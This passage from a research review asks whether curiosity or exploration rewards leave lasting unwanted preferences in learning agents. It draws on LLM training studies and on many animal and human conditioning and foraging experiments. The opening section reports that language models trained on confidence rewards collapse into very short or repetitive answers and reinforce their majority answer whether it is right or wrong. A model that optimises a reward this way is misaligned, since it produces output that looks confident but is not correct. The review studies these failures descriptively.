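That protection may only be temporary. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards for confidence or agreement, including the one used by Zhao and colleagues. In nearly every setting, performance rose and then fell, and even the most stable set-up collapsed after about 1,000 steps. A reward for the total probability of an answer produced very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards for low uncertainty produced repetition,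 because repeated text is easy to predict.

He and colleagues attribute the pattern to a process that amplifies whatever the model already favours. Suppose 60 percent of its answers to a problem agree, and the model is rewarded for giving the majority answer. With one plausible setting of their formula, fully optimizing for that reward would raise the share to 80 percent, and a second round would raise it to 92 percent, whether or not the answer is right. Actual training updates move the share only part of the way. When they trained a model on 25 problems separately, using one of the uncertainty rewards, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, training reinforced the original answer.

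All these failures occurred while the reward was active, so they do not show that a model stays overconfident or repetitive after the reward ends.

### Measuring curiosity without retraining

Rewarding a model for learning progress usually means retraining it after each observation to see how much its predictions improve. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) investigates an alternative that takes less computation. Through in-context learning, language models and similar systems can improve their predictions as examples accumulate in their input, without any change to their weights. A second program could in principle be rewarded for collecting observations that improve those predictions.

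They first prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of the model's predictions can match information gain in all environments where outcomes are partly random and also depend on the previous situation. This is because an observation can improve later predictions without teaching the model anything about how the world works. For example, seeing the delivery robot in the kitchen makes it easier to predict that the robot will be in the hall next, even if the model already knows the building perfectly.

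The problem does not arise when each outcome depends only on the chosen action and the unknown facts, as in a series of separate experiments. One proposed reward for this case compares how well the model predicts all later observations with and without the current observation in its input. As the series gets longer, this reward approaches the information gain.

They tested the new reward on estimating an unknown function, on the code-breaking game Mastermind, and on Alchemy, a game about discovering how potions transform stones. In the ordinary version of Mastermind, a reward for surprise worked about as well as training directly for the task. In the function task and in noisy versions of both games, the reward for surprise did worse than choosing at random, another case of the noisy-television problem. The new reward still worked well in these settings.

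The predictors in these tests were models trained for each environment. Elmoznino and colleagues caution that large general-purpose models are often poorly calibrated, so the method might not transfer easily to them. They measured how informative the collected observations were, but did not test what the trained policies would seek once the reward ended.

### Habits that spread beyond their reward

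None of these studies removed an exploration bonus and then tested for lasting habits. Dai and colleagues came closest by removing their bonus abruptly partway through training. The model scored higher in mathematics than it did without any bonus, and the randomness of its answers was steadier than under a constant bonus. This is mildly reassuring, but neither measure shows whether the model still preferred unusual phrasing, particularly outside mathematics.

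A case that involved no exploration bonus provides some indirect evidence. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. ChatGPT offered an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward meant to encourage that style tended to favour answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins.

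The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. But the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins spread to other settings during training, and mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them.

It is less clear whether the habit continued after the reward ended. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. But its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward may still have been active. The text it learned to imitate also contained many examples of the words. OpenAI describes a loop in which a rewarded habit appears in a model's answers, some of those answers become training data, and the habit grows stronger.

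The models' habit of using goblin metaphors is not an unintended drive in the sense used here, since nothing suggests that they gave up task reward for it. The loop does resemble the replay buffer that keeps old bonuses in the training data. If a designer removed an exploration bonus but trained the next model on the old model's answers, the next model might learn the old one's habits in the same way. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so its account does not show whether removing the reward would have been enough.

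## Laboratory experiments on reward cues in animals and people

Psychologists have long used outcome devaluation and similar tests to see whether a cue still attracts an animal, but researchers have rarely tried such tests on artificial agents. The animal experiments can show whether a learned attraction persists after it stops being useful, and what ends it. But the reward is usually food, and the experiments include nothing equivalent to a curiosity bonus, so they can't show whether exploration creates unwanted preferences.

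### Animals that approach the signal

In the standard experiment, a metal lever slides into a rat's cage for eight seconds. When it slides out, food drops into a cup nearby, whatever the rat has done. Many rats wait by the cup, and psychologists call them goal-trackers. Others, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and sniff, grab or gnaw it, and collect the food afterwards.

Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, pooled results from 1,878 rats. They scored each rat from −1 (cup only) to +1 (lever only) by averaging three comparisons of its responses to the two objects: how often it touched each one, on what share of trials, and how quickly. A rat that pressed the lever 30 times and entered the cup 10 times would get (30 − 10)/40, or 0.5, on the first comparison. Most rats favoured the cup on the first day,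 probably because they had already learned to fetch food from it. By the fourth and fifth days, the scores had separated into two clusters. Meyer and colleagues classed rats scoring at least 0.5 as sign-trackers and those at −0.5 or below as goal-trackers. On average, rats in both groups made only their preferred response on more than 80 percent of trials.

The lever is also a more effective reward in itself for sign-trackers, who will learn a new action just to make it appear. This matches the third step of the hypothesis, in which what the signal pointed to acquires value of its own.

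### When approaching the cue costs food

Gnawing a lever for eight seconds does a rat no harm, but the same tendency made pigeons lose food in an experiment by Hearst and Jenkins that Meyer and colleagues describe. The pigeons were in a long box with a light at one end and a feeder at the other. The light signaled that the feeder would soon open briefly. The pigeons went to the light and pecked it, so they reached the feeder too late.

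*Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) describes a stricter test by Williams and Williams. A disc lit up for six seconds and grain followed, unless the pigeon pecked the disc, which cancelled the grain on that trial. Ten birds trained under this rule from the start, so pecking the lit disc never produced grain for them. All ten began pecking anyway, and nine continued. Other birds, which had first received grain for pecking, slowed slightly when the rule changed but kept pecking through more than 1,000 trials.

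An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent should do better than the pigeons. Suppose a pigeon pecks on half the trials. Grain then follows the light half the time, so a temporal-difference learner would value the lit disc at about half a serving. But pecking is worth nothing, and holding back is worth a full serving. An agent that learns a separate value for each action, and tries both often enough, will stop pecking. The pigeons behaved as if their attraction to the light made them peck directly, regardless of the result.

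The rule also sustains the bird's attraction to the light. If a bird pecked on every trial, it would stop getting grain, and the light should lose its appeal. But then the bird would peck less, and each trial without a peck would bring grain and presumably restore some of that appeal.

Rats under the same rule press the lever less and less, but they may not be learning to leave it alone. In *Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization and uncover different response dynamics*, Smith gave rats 12 ordinary sessions, then five in which pressing the lever cancelled the food. The rats pressed less, but video showed that many kept biting and sniffing the lever without moving it far enough to register. When the food stopped altogether, pressing fell in much the same way, but the biting and sniffing died out too.

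So the lever stayed attractive while it still signaled food and lost its attraction when it no longer did. The second case is closer to that of the delivery robot, whose doors stop leading to any bonus. It suggests that this kind of attraction fades once the reward is gone, provided the learner keeps encountering the cue and keeps learning. Sign-tracking seems to take longer to fade than goal-tracking, though, according to two studies that Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015) cite in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*.

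### After the reward loses its value

Morrison and colleagues wanted to know whether sign-trackers approach the lever because they have the food in mind. They trained 48 rats with a lever that signaled a drop of sugar solution. Then they let half the rats drink the solution in their home cages and immediately injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other rats got the same injection without the solution, then drank the solution a day later and got a harmless injection, so they had no reason to connect the sugar with the illness. The procedure worked, as many rats in the first group would not drink the solution in a later test.

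Before that drinking test, all the rats went back to the lever for 20 trials without sugar. They had not tasted the solution in the test chamber since their illness, so any change in their behaviour had to come from combining what they had separately learned about the lever predicting sugar and sugar being followed by illness. Morrison and colleagues analysed the first ten trials, before the absence of sugar could have much effect.

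They had divided the rats at the median score, which put 12 sign-trackers and 12 goal-trackers in each half of the experiment. Goal-trackers with the aversion pressed the lever more than before and tended to visit the sugar receptacle less. Sign-trackers with the aversion did not significantly change either behaviour, and kept approaching the lever even though they would now refuse to drink the sugar solution it signalled.

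The group that showed no change was small, with only twelve rats, but there was also a clear trend across all 24 rats with the aversion. The more a rat had favoured the receptacle in training, the more its behaviour shifted, and its earlier score accounted for 40 percent of the variation in the shift. The control rats showed no such relationship.

More awkwardly, few of these sign-trackers would have counted as sign-trackers in other studies. The median score was −0.466, so many of them visited the receptacle more than they pressed the lever. Morrison and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the breed of rat and the liquid reward. Rats tend to lick a lever that signals liquid and bite one that signals solid food, and licking may not register as a press.

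The sign-trackers also kept visiting the receptacle after the devaluation. This suggests that the persistence depends on how the animal learned, which can't be inferred just from where it goes. *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* supports this interpretation. In that experiment, a light signaled food, and the food was then paired with illness. Rats that later turned out to be sign-trackers kept going to the food cup when the light came on, while the others went less often.

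Derman and colleagues got a different result. According to *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model*, they found that sign-tracking was sensitive to devaluation but had no goal-trackers for comparison. Their result shows that sign-tracking can respond to a loss of value, but not whether it responds as readily as goal-tracking does.

The place where the animal falls ill may explain much of the disagreement. In *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens*, pairing the reward with illness four or five times in the test chamber steeply reduced both sign-tracking and goal-tracking. The paper also cites an experiment in which devaluation reduced sign-tracking only if it took place in the test chamber. Goal-tracking is easier to change, and declines even if the rat fell ill in a different cage or has only eaten its fill. Sign-tracking most plausibly resists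 devaluation but can still be reduced by it.

Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020) note in *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* that goal-trackers turn increasingly to the lever as training goes on, so the division between the two kinds of rat is not fixed. Longer training might therefore leave more animals with an attraction that is hard to revise.

This probably shouldn't much surprise someone who works with artificial agents. A model-free learner stores values and updates them from experience, without predicting what will follow. It would also have kept approaching the lever for those ten trials, since nothing had happened there to change the lever's stored value. The delivery robot is in the same position just after its bonus ends, when its value for opening a door is still 0.9. The experiment by Morrison and colleagues shows that some rats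 behave like this too, but it ended too early to show how long they would have continued.

### What dopamine does

Psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about why the lever attracts some rats, and much of the disagreement concerns dopamine. Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026) review the dispute in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*.

On one account, a burst of dopamine signals a prediction error, the δ of temporal-difference learning. At first the burst comes when food arrives unexpectedly. As the animal learns that food follows the lever, the burst comes when the lever appears, and the food no longer causes one. On the other account, dopamine gives the lever its incentive salience.

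Sign-trackers fit both accounts, because their dopamine bursts shift from the food to the lever. Goal-trackers are harder for the prediction-error account to explain, because they learn equally well that the lever predicts food, yet their dopamine bursts still occur in response to the food. Blocking dopamine also prevents rats from learning to sign-track but leaves goal-tracking intact. If dopamine were the brain's general signal for learning predictions, blocking it should impair both kinds of learning.

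Heck and colleagues describe a compromise in which the animals use two learning systems. In sign-trackers, prediction errors carried by dopamine attach value directly to the cue. Goal-trackers rely more on a model of which events follow which, which they can learn without dopamine. Some evidence from people supports this. Schad, Smolka and colleagues (2020) tracked the eye movements of 129 men while cues signaled rewards elsewhere on a screen. Brain scans showed a reward prediction error in the sign-trackers but not in the goal-trackers.

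If the compromise is right, sign-trackers are the animals that learn most like an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, and their attraction to the lever is largely a stored value. On a pure incentive-salience account, the attraction also requires something that such agents lack. Heck and colleagues also cite recent modelling in which sign-trackers updated the values of cues more slowly. Slow updating would make an attraction last longer, but not permanently.

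The effect of unreliable rewards is more relevant to exploration. Rats respond more strongly to a cue that only sometimes precedes food than to one that always does. Simple temporal-difference learning predicts the reverse, since a cue that precedes food half the time should have half the value. Heck and colleagues report that the stronger response seems to last even after the uncertainty diminishes or disappears.

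They think the effect evolved because it makes animals explore and gather information when rewards are unpredictable. If so, it is the closest thing in these experiments to a curiosity bonus that leaves a lasting attraction. But uncertainty may instead keep dopamine high because the animal never finishes learning, or it may make the animal try harder in general. The cue was also paired with food throughout, so the lasting attraction may come as much from the food as from the uncertainty.

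### A repellent cue that became attractive

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) provides the strongest evidence that a cue's pull can be more than a stored value. It reports the kind of salt experiment discussed earlier with the model of incentive salience.

Twelve rats learned about three levers, each with its own sound. After one lever appeared, a tube squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. After another, it squirted sugar solution, and nothing followed the third. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

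After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that make the body act as if it were badly short of salt, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt. The first time it appeared, the rats went to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their response to the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Sign-trackers and goal-trackers reacted alike.

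The rats had only ever found the salt disgusting, so ordinary temporal-difference learning can't explain the change. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a learned value of −1 would become −1 + log 10, or 1.3, if the bodily factor κ rose from 1 to 10. Since the sugar lever was unaffected, κ must be specific to salt.

The rats' later behavior matters at least as much for leftover preferences. Later on the test day, they tasted the salt solution and appeared to enjoy it. Over the following days, they had free access to salt and their bodies recovered. When Robinson and Berridge tested the salt lever again, it had lost much of its attraction, even though the rats had enjoyed their last taste of the strong solution. A learner that relied only on stored experience would have had more reason than before to approach the lever. The same mechanism that created the attraction had also removed most of it,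 without any further learning about the lever.

Dopamine's role is less certain. The salt lever and the salt shortage together produced a large rise in a marker of brain activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in this region left animals' appetite for salt intact. The two findings don't directly conflict, because wanting salt and being drawn to a lever that signals salt may depend on different mechanisms.

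### Rats that had to learn what sugar water was worth

Another well-known experiment seems to show the opposite. Steven Byrnes compares the two in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*.

In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty and disconnected both devices. The thirsty rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, even though only the lever had given them a drink. Other rats had already tried sugar water and pellets while thirsty, with no lever or chain present. These rats strongly preferred the lever in the same test. Apparently a rat has to drink sugar water while thirsty before it will act on the fact that sugar water relieves thirst.

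Rats changed their response to salt immediately, but changed their response to sugar water only after experience. Byrnes explains this difference with two routes by which a change in the body can affect behaviour.

1. The brain learns to predict how good a plan will turn out to be, much as a value function does. This prediction can take thirst into account, but only if the animal has experienced the relevant outcome while thirsty.
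2. The brain also learns to predict specific bodily events, such as the taste of salt. These predictions go to inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which already contain the equivalent of a rule that salt is good when the body lacks it.

On this account, the salt lever triggered a prediction of salt, and the inborn circuits responded differently to that prediction once the body seemed to need salt. Byrnes proposes that predictions of bodily events fade quickly with delay and distraction. The salt arrived as its lever withdrew, but a rat that wanted sugar water had to press a lever, walk to the dispenser and push open a flap. By then, the link between pressing and drinking was too weak to activate the inborn circuits.

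In an early experiment that supports this view, Balleine trained some rats to press a lever for food while hungry, then tested them when they were full. They pressed the lever eagerly but seldom opened the flap to get at the food. Rats trained when full and tested when hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Opening the flap, the last step before eating, depended on the rats' current hunger, while pressing the lever depended on how hungry they had been in training. The smell of food at the flap might have caused the difference, but Byrnes reports that a more careful study in 1995 confirmed that an action's distance from the reward matters.

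Robinson and Berridge explain the contrast similarly. They think an immediate change in behavior requires a distinctive cue, like the lever in their experiment, that can itself become attractive. An animal that chooses between actions by remembering how good their results were has to taste the result again in its new state before its choices change.

In another experiment that Byrnes describes, a cage had salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. A lever opened the salt-water door for some rats and the plain-water door for others, while the remaining door opened by itself from time to time. When the experimenters made the rats crave salt, both groups pressed the lever equally often, even though it had never brought salt to one group. But how much they pressed depended on how often they had encountered salt water in that cage. Byrnes suggests that the cage reminded the rats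 of salt and excited them, and that pressing the lever was the obvious thing to do. An attraction can therefore drive actions that have nothing to do with getting what the animal wants.

Byrnes acknowledges weak points in his explanation. When other researchers repeated the sugar-water experiment with a more dilute solution, thirsty rats preferred the lever straight away. Dickinson and Balleine attribute this to weak sugar water tasting much like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty. The salt result might have a similar explanation. Laboratory rats may sometimes run slightly short of salt, and their ordinary food is slightly salty, so they could have learned a general rule long before the experiment. Byrnes thinks this is less likely but has not ruled it out.

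### How long rewarded colours hold the eye

People also keep noticing things that used to bring rewards, though the distracting colours in the 2011 experiment by Anderson and colleagues lost their effect within the session.

In *Reward predictions bias attentional selection*, Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2013) found that such colours are most distracting when people have just received a large reward and expect another, even though these rewards are unrelated to the colour. So the distraction depends on present circumstances as well as past payments, which is somewhat reminiscent of the salt lever.

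The distraction can also reduce what people earn. *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer (PIT)* (González, Garre-Frutos and colleagues, 2025) describes a task of this kind, in which participants look for a diamond among circles and earn 0.1 points for every millisecond they respond under one second. If one of the circles has a certain colour, the points are multiplied by ten. Looking at that circle never helps, and a delay of 20 milliseconds on such a trial loses them 20 points instead of the usual 2. People are still typically slower when the high-reward colour appears. This is a mild human version of the pigeons' mistake, because the colour attracts attention by signalling a reward, and looking at it reduces that reward.

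Researchers agree less on how long the effect lasts. Milner, MacLean and Giesbrecht (2023), in *The persistence of value-driven attention capture is task-dependent*, trained people to associate a colour with reward and tested them a week later without any reward. Whether the colour still captured attention depended on the task. This makes it hard to give a single figure for how long the attraction lasts. An artificial agent could similarly pass one test for a leftover attraction and fail another.

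All of these tests measure delays of a fraction of a second. They show that a reward can have a lasting effect on attention, but a person who glances at a red circle is not trying to obtain one.

### From animals to artificial agents

Most artificial agents have nothing like the inborn circuits that changed the rats' response to the salt lever, so some of the most striking animal results are poor evidence about agents. A change in a robot's internal state will not suddenly attract it to a door it has learned to avoid. The robot might learn to seek a charging station when its battery is low, but only if its training included a low battery. Similarly, some rats had to drink sugar water while thirsty before they knew its value.

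Without these circuits, artificial agents also lack a safeguard. When the rats no longer needed salt, the lever lost much of its attraction without any new experience of the salt. An ordinary agent has no equivalent mechanism, so only further experience can lower a value left over from a curiosity bonus. Artificial agents are therefore less likely to develop sudden new attractions, but those they have already learned are harder to remove without retraining.

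Designers could build in something similar by keeping separate values for the task and the bonus, as Szita and Lőrincz did. The weight η on the bonus value then acts like a κ for curiosity, except that the designer has to change η, while the rat's body changes κ automatically.

The pigeons that lost food by pecking are also a poor guide to how agents behave. Their behaviour depends on a direct link between the value of a cue and the urge to approach it. Agents usually choose by the value of each action or by a policy trained on the results of actions, so they can learn that approaching the cue is a mistake. They would therefore probably stop behaviour that loses them reward sooner than the pigeon results suggest.

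The devaluation experiments carry over better to artificial agents, because a model-free agent's stored values also don't depend on any idea of the outcome. The rats could still learn, and other experiments suggest that the lever would eventually have stopped attracting them. But developers often stop an agent's learning before they deploy it. Such an agent would remain, throughout its deployment, like Morrison and colleagues' rats in their first few trials, before experience could correct them.

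## Studies of foraging animals

The rats in the conditioning experiments had little exploring to do, because the lever was presented to them. A foraging animal has to pick out food from its surroundings and decide which places to revisit. Experiments on foraging show how such priorities form and what disadvantages they have, and some also provide evidence about how long they last.

### Search images

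Insect-eating birds take common prey more often than its numbers would explain, and they tend to overlook rare prey. In 1960 the biologist Luuk Tinbergen suggested that a bird looks for one kind of prey at a time by attending to that prey's features. Biologists call this hunting by search image.

*Searching image in blue jays* (Bond and Kamil, 1999) describes how Pietrewicz and Kamil brought the idea into the laboratory by having blue jays search photographs for camouflaged moths. The jays were quicker and more accurate during a run of one kind of moth than when two kinds were mixed. Bond and Kamil then tested six jays with three kinds of digitized moth on a speckled computer background. Half the pictures contained no moth. A jay got half a mealworm for pecking a moth. Pecking a green disc to reject the picture brought no food, but it shortened the wait for the next one.

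Accuracy rose by an average of 19.8 percent over a block of trials when every moth in the block was of the same kind, but by only 4.3 percent when the kinds were mixed.

To measure how much this focus impaired the jays' ability to find other kinds of moth, Bond and Kamil followed each block with a moth of one chosen kind. After a run of fairly conspicuous moths, the jays were worse at finding a better-hidden kind than they were after a mixed block, but a run of well-hidden moths did not make them miss conspicuous ones. The average drop across all changes of kind was not statistically significant, so the effect appears only when these two cases are separated. Earlier studies had found the same asymmetry, so it is probably real. But it may arise because easy finds teach a jay to give up on a picture sooner, and Bond and Kamil had no clean way to test that.

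*Limited attention* reports that jays detected less when they looked for two kinds of prey at once than when they concentrated on one. Having to switch between kinds did not reduce their detection.

The jays got the same food for every moth, so a run of one kind gave them no reason to want it more, but it did change what they noticed. What a bird notices affects what it can learn. Suppose a tree holds ten common moths and two rare ones, and a bird finds 70 percent of each. One find in six is a rare moth. If a search image raises the rate for the common kind to 80 percent and lowers it for the rare kind to 50 percent, only one find in nine is rare, and the bird has less chance to learn that the rare kind is worth looking for. This is the second step of the hypothesis, in which what a learner explores shapes what it learns.

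These studies provide little evidence of the fourth step, in which the priority lasts. The jays' focus did not fade over gaps of up to three minutes, but Bond and Kamil think a gap may need to be at least about that long to reveal any fading. They also argue that a search image must lapse after enough fruitless searching, because otherwise birds would not turn to other prey when one kind became scarce.

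### Food first met when hungry

Value that an animal learns while hungry seems to last better than value it learns after eating. Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik (2004), in *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*, taught twelve wild-caught starlings to peck two coloured keys for food. Each bird met one key when hungry and the other when it had recently eaten. The birds earned the same food equally often from both keys. When the two keys later appeared together, the starlings preferred the one they had met when hungrier.

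Pompilio and Kacelnik (2005), in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, measured how much extra delay starlings would accept to get food from a key they had met when hungry rather than one they had met when fed. The "fed" key always delivered food after 10 seconds, while the "hungry" key took 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds, depending on the treatment. With equal delays, the birds strongly preferred the "hungry" key. The preference weakened as the delay grew and disappeared at 17.5 seconds, so a history of hunger offset about 7.5 seconds of extra waiting. The birds had learned the delays correctly, so they were not choosing the slower key by mistake.

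Pompilio, Kacelnik and Behmer found the same kind of preference in locusts, which are only distantly related to birds. *Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006) describes how they gave hungry locusts grass that tasted of peppermint, and gave the same locusts a lemon flavour when they were less hungry. Afterwards the locusts behaved as if peppermint were better. When the researchers reversed the treatment, the locusts preferred lemon.

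*Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022) reports that an animal's hunger at the time of choosing has no effect on its preference in experiments of this type, which also include fish and pigeons. The salt lever, by contrast, became attractive as soon as the rats' bodies seemed to need salt. The starlings behaved more like an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which stores a value and acts on it later.

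*Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* reproduces the preference with a prediction error that depends on the animal's state. In a simplified version, a meal is worth 1 to a hungry starling and 0.5 to a fed one, so the stored value settles at 1 for the key the bird learned while hungry and 0.5 for the key it learned while fed. A bird that chooses by stored value will prefer the first key, however hungry it is when it chooses.

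This is the closest parallel in animals to value formed under a curiosity bonus. Hunger raises the reward during learning, as a bonus does, and the extra value remains after the hunger has passed. The parallel also suggests how such a preference might end. If the starling were now always well fed and the hungry key were slower, a meal from that key might be worth only 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, a bird that always takes the option with the higher stored value would choose the slower key 18 times before its stored value fell below 0.5, and would get 0.1 less each time than from the other key. If the two keys were equally fast, the stored value of the hungry key would fall towards 0.5 but stay above it, so the bird would never switch, but it would lose nothing by its preference.

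Pompilio and Kacelnik measured the strength of the preference rather than how many choices it takes to wear off, so it is unclear how closely real starlings follow this pattern. The hungry key also kept delivering food, whereas a door that once earned a novelty bonus may lead to nothing, so the door's value should fall faster.

Effort, like hunger, can become part of a stored value. In other experiments that Kacelnik and colleagues describe, starlings had to fly back and forth more times to use one option than another. They later preferred the signal for the option that had required more work, even though the extra flights were no longer necessary. Extra waiting did not have this effect.

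Starlings' preference for a food option also depended on the other option in the setting where they learned it. In one setting, food took either 5 or 10 seconds to arrive, and in another it took either 10 or 20. The birds met the options one at a time, so they made no choices during training. When they later had to choose between the two 10-second options, they preferred the one that had been the better of its pair. But they had no preference when the better option of one pair took 14 seconds and the worse option of the other took 10.

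Kuo and Chiao (2020), in *Learned valuation during forage decision-making in cuttlefish*, found a similar effect in cuttlefish, which normally choose two shrimps over one. After six rewarded choices of one shrimp over none, they chose one shrimp over two significantly more often. Cuttlefish that had eaten six small shrimps without making any choice still preferred two, so fullness did not cause the change.

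An agent that learns only the value of each option would not make the starlings' mistake, since a 10-second delay has the same value in either setting. An actor-critic agent might, because its actor learns from results that are better than the critic expected. An object that was the best available early in training could then keep some advantage over a better one that appeared later. This is speculative, as the critic would normally adjust its expectations to each setting.

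Kacelnik and colleagues regard valuation by past need as probably adaptive in nature, because a source that feeds an animal in hard times contributes more to its survival. *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?* (2016) casts doubt on this by presenting a simpler mechanism, based on limited computing ability, that performs better in a simulated environment where other researchers had claimed an evolutionary advantage for this kind of valuation. The preference might then be a by-product of learning with limited computation. The dispute matters less to an engineer than to a biologist, because a preference that was useful on average can still lead an agent to the slower key.

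### Working for food that is also free

Many animals will work for food even when identical food is freely available beside them, a behaviour psychologists call contrafreeloading. The usual explanation is that the animal's effort, which otherwise seems wasted, gives it information about where else it could eat.

Bean, Mason and Bateson (1999) tested this defence in *Contrafreeloading in starlings*. Eight starlings could eat turkey crumbs from an open dish or probe through a plastic membrane for crumbs mixed with sand. They ate more from the sand when the membrane was opaque and more from the open dish when it was transparent. Probing took the same work in both cases, so a simple liking for it cannot explain the difference. The birds probed more when that was the only way to find out what was under the membrane.

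In a second experiment, twelve starlings had four dishes with coloured rims. One dish contained only crumbs, one a quarter crumbs, one an eighth crumbs, and one only sand. Bean and colleagues then removed the best dish and filled the others with only sand, so the birds could rely only on memory. The birds reliably went first to the dish that had been second best.

So the starlings had learned something useful, but those that had done little extra work chose about as well as those that had done a lot. Making the birds hungrier beforehand reduced their sampling without any apparent loss of knowledge. This suggests that much of the sampling was unnecessary, although the first dish a bird tries is a crude measure of what it knows.

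The information hypothesis can also fit opposite results. Bean and colleagues discuss a study in which gerbils worked less for food when its location was more uncertain. The researcher attributed this to information being useless if the world changes too fast. Bean and colleagues point out that the opposite result would have fitted equally well, since in a constant world there is soon nothing left to learn. The hypothesis makes a definite prediction only if one first specifies how fast the world changes and how long the information stays useful.

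A rival explanation, closer to learned salience, is that work itself may become attractive to an animal that has often obtained food by working. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)*, trained six budgerigars to dig through wood shavings and pierce plastic wrap to reach food, and compared them with six untrained birds. Given a choice between an easier task and a harder one, the trained birds spent a larger share of their time on the harder one than the untrained birds did. Training made no significant difference when the alternative was free food, the comparison most relevant to contrafreeloading.

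Even in the positive result, the trained birds may have spent more time at the hardest container simply because they were better at opening it. They got food in 33 of the 62 trials in which they tried it, compared with 10 of 37 for untrained birds. To show that the work had become attractive in itself, an experiment would have to make the work yield no food and test whether the trained birds kept doing it.

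The behaviour varies widely between individuals and species. Of the twelve budgerigars, six strongly favoured working when they were not hungry, one took only free food, and one never made a choice. *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference* found that dogs are willing to work for food but don't prefer to. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*, found that cats prefer free food. According to *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task*, nobody has reported contrafreeloading in wild animals. One possible reason is that wild animals seldom have enough free food to make gathering information the better use of their time.

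Hunger reduced the behaviour in both starlings and budgerigars. An animal that stops sampling when it urgently needs food has some control over its exploration. A curiosity bonus with a fixed weight lacks this control, so it competes with the task just as strongly when the agent is failing at it.

Past conditions can nevertheless have a lasting effect on the urge to explore. *Early life adversity increases foraging and information gathering in European starlings* (2015) compared starlings with their disadvantaged siblings. Slight disadvantages early in life, such as social stress or an insecure food supply, seemed to have a lasting effect on how the birds foraged, even though none of them had gone short of food. The effect was a general tendency to gather information rather than an attraction to a particular object. The tendency may also reflect a change in how the birds developed, which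 would have no obvious counterpart in an agent's stored values.

### Uncertainty and the wish to know

Two accounts of why animals investigate uncertain things make different predictions about when they will stop. In the first, uncertainty itself makes a cue more attractive, as it seemed to do for the rats with unreliable food cues. Heck and colleagues describe a related effect in people, who pay more attention to cues with uncertain outcomes even when this makes them perform worse. Early and prolonged exposure to uncertainty may also sensitize animals in a lasting way, much as addictive drugs do.

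Peterson and Verstynen's *A way around the exploration-exploitation dilemma* offers the second account, in which animals explore to learn about the world, and learning is a goal separate from reward. The paper notes that animals sometimes seek information even when this means getting less reward. A central axiom of its theory is that an observation has no value if it doesn't change the animal's memory. A surprising observation therefore has no value if the animal can't learn from it, so a noisy television would not hold the animal's attention.

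Their model never adds curiosity to reward. It lets two separate policies take turns. If E is the value of what the agent last learned and R is the last reward, the agent explores when

E − η > R

where η is a boredom threshold, and otherwise it goes after reward. Imagine a bee with a threshold of 0.05 whose last flower was empty, so that R = 0. If its last look around a new part of the meadow was worth 0.2 in learning, it goes on exploring. Once each look teaches it less than 0.05, it goes back to collecting nectar. If someone replants the meadow, there is more to learn and exploration can resume.

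On this account, an animal should lose interest in a cue once it has learned everything about it, including how unreliable it is. A rat that has seen food follow a lever on half of a thousand trials can learn almost nothing from the next trial. If the lever stays especially attractive, the first account explains this better. The lasting effect of uncertainty in rats suggests the first account is right, though the cue's past pairing with food might also explain the effect.

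### Fruit flies and simulated curiosity

A more direct way to connect animals with curiosity bonuses is to train artificial agents on different bonuses and see which ones behave like an animal. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic goals for autonomous agents*, made this comparison with fruit flies. They used recordings of nine flies walking in darkness on a small floating ball, with their heads held still. Activity in one region of a fly's brain predicted whether it would turn left or right about 8 to 15 seconds later with 66.5 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The fly's movements in the same period predicted the turn with 60.5 percent accuracy.

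Kutscher and colleagues trained a simulated fly with each of 20 intrinsic rewards and no task reward. Ten times a second, the agent chose one of seven actions, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. The agent trained among obstacles and smells. The researchers then froze each policy and tested it on a virtual ball with no sights or smells.

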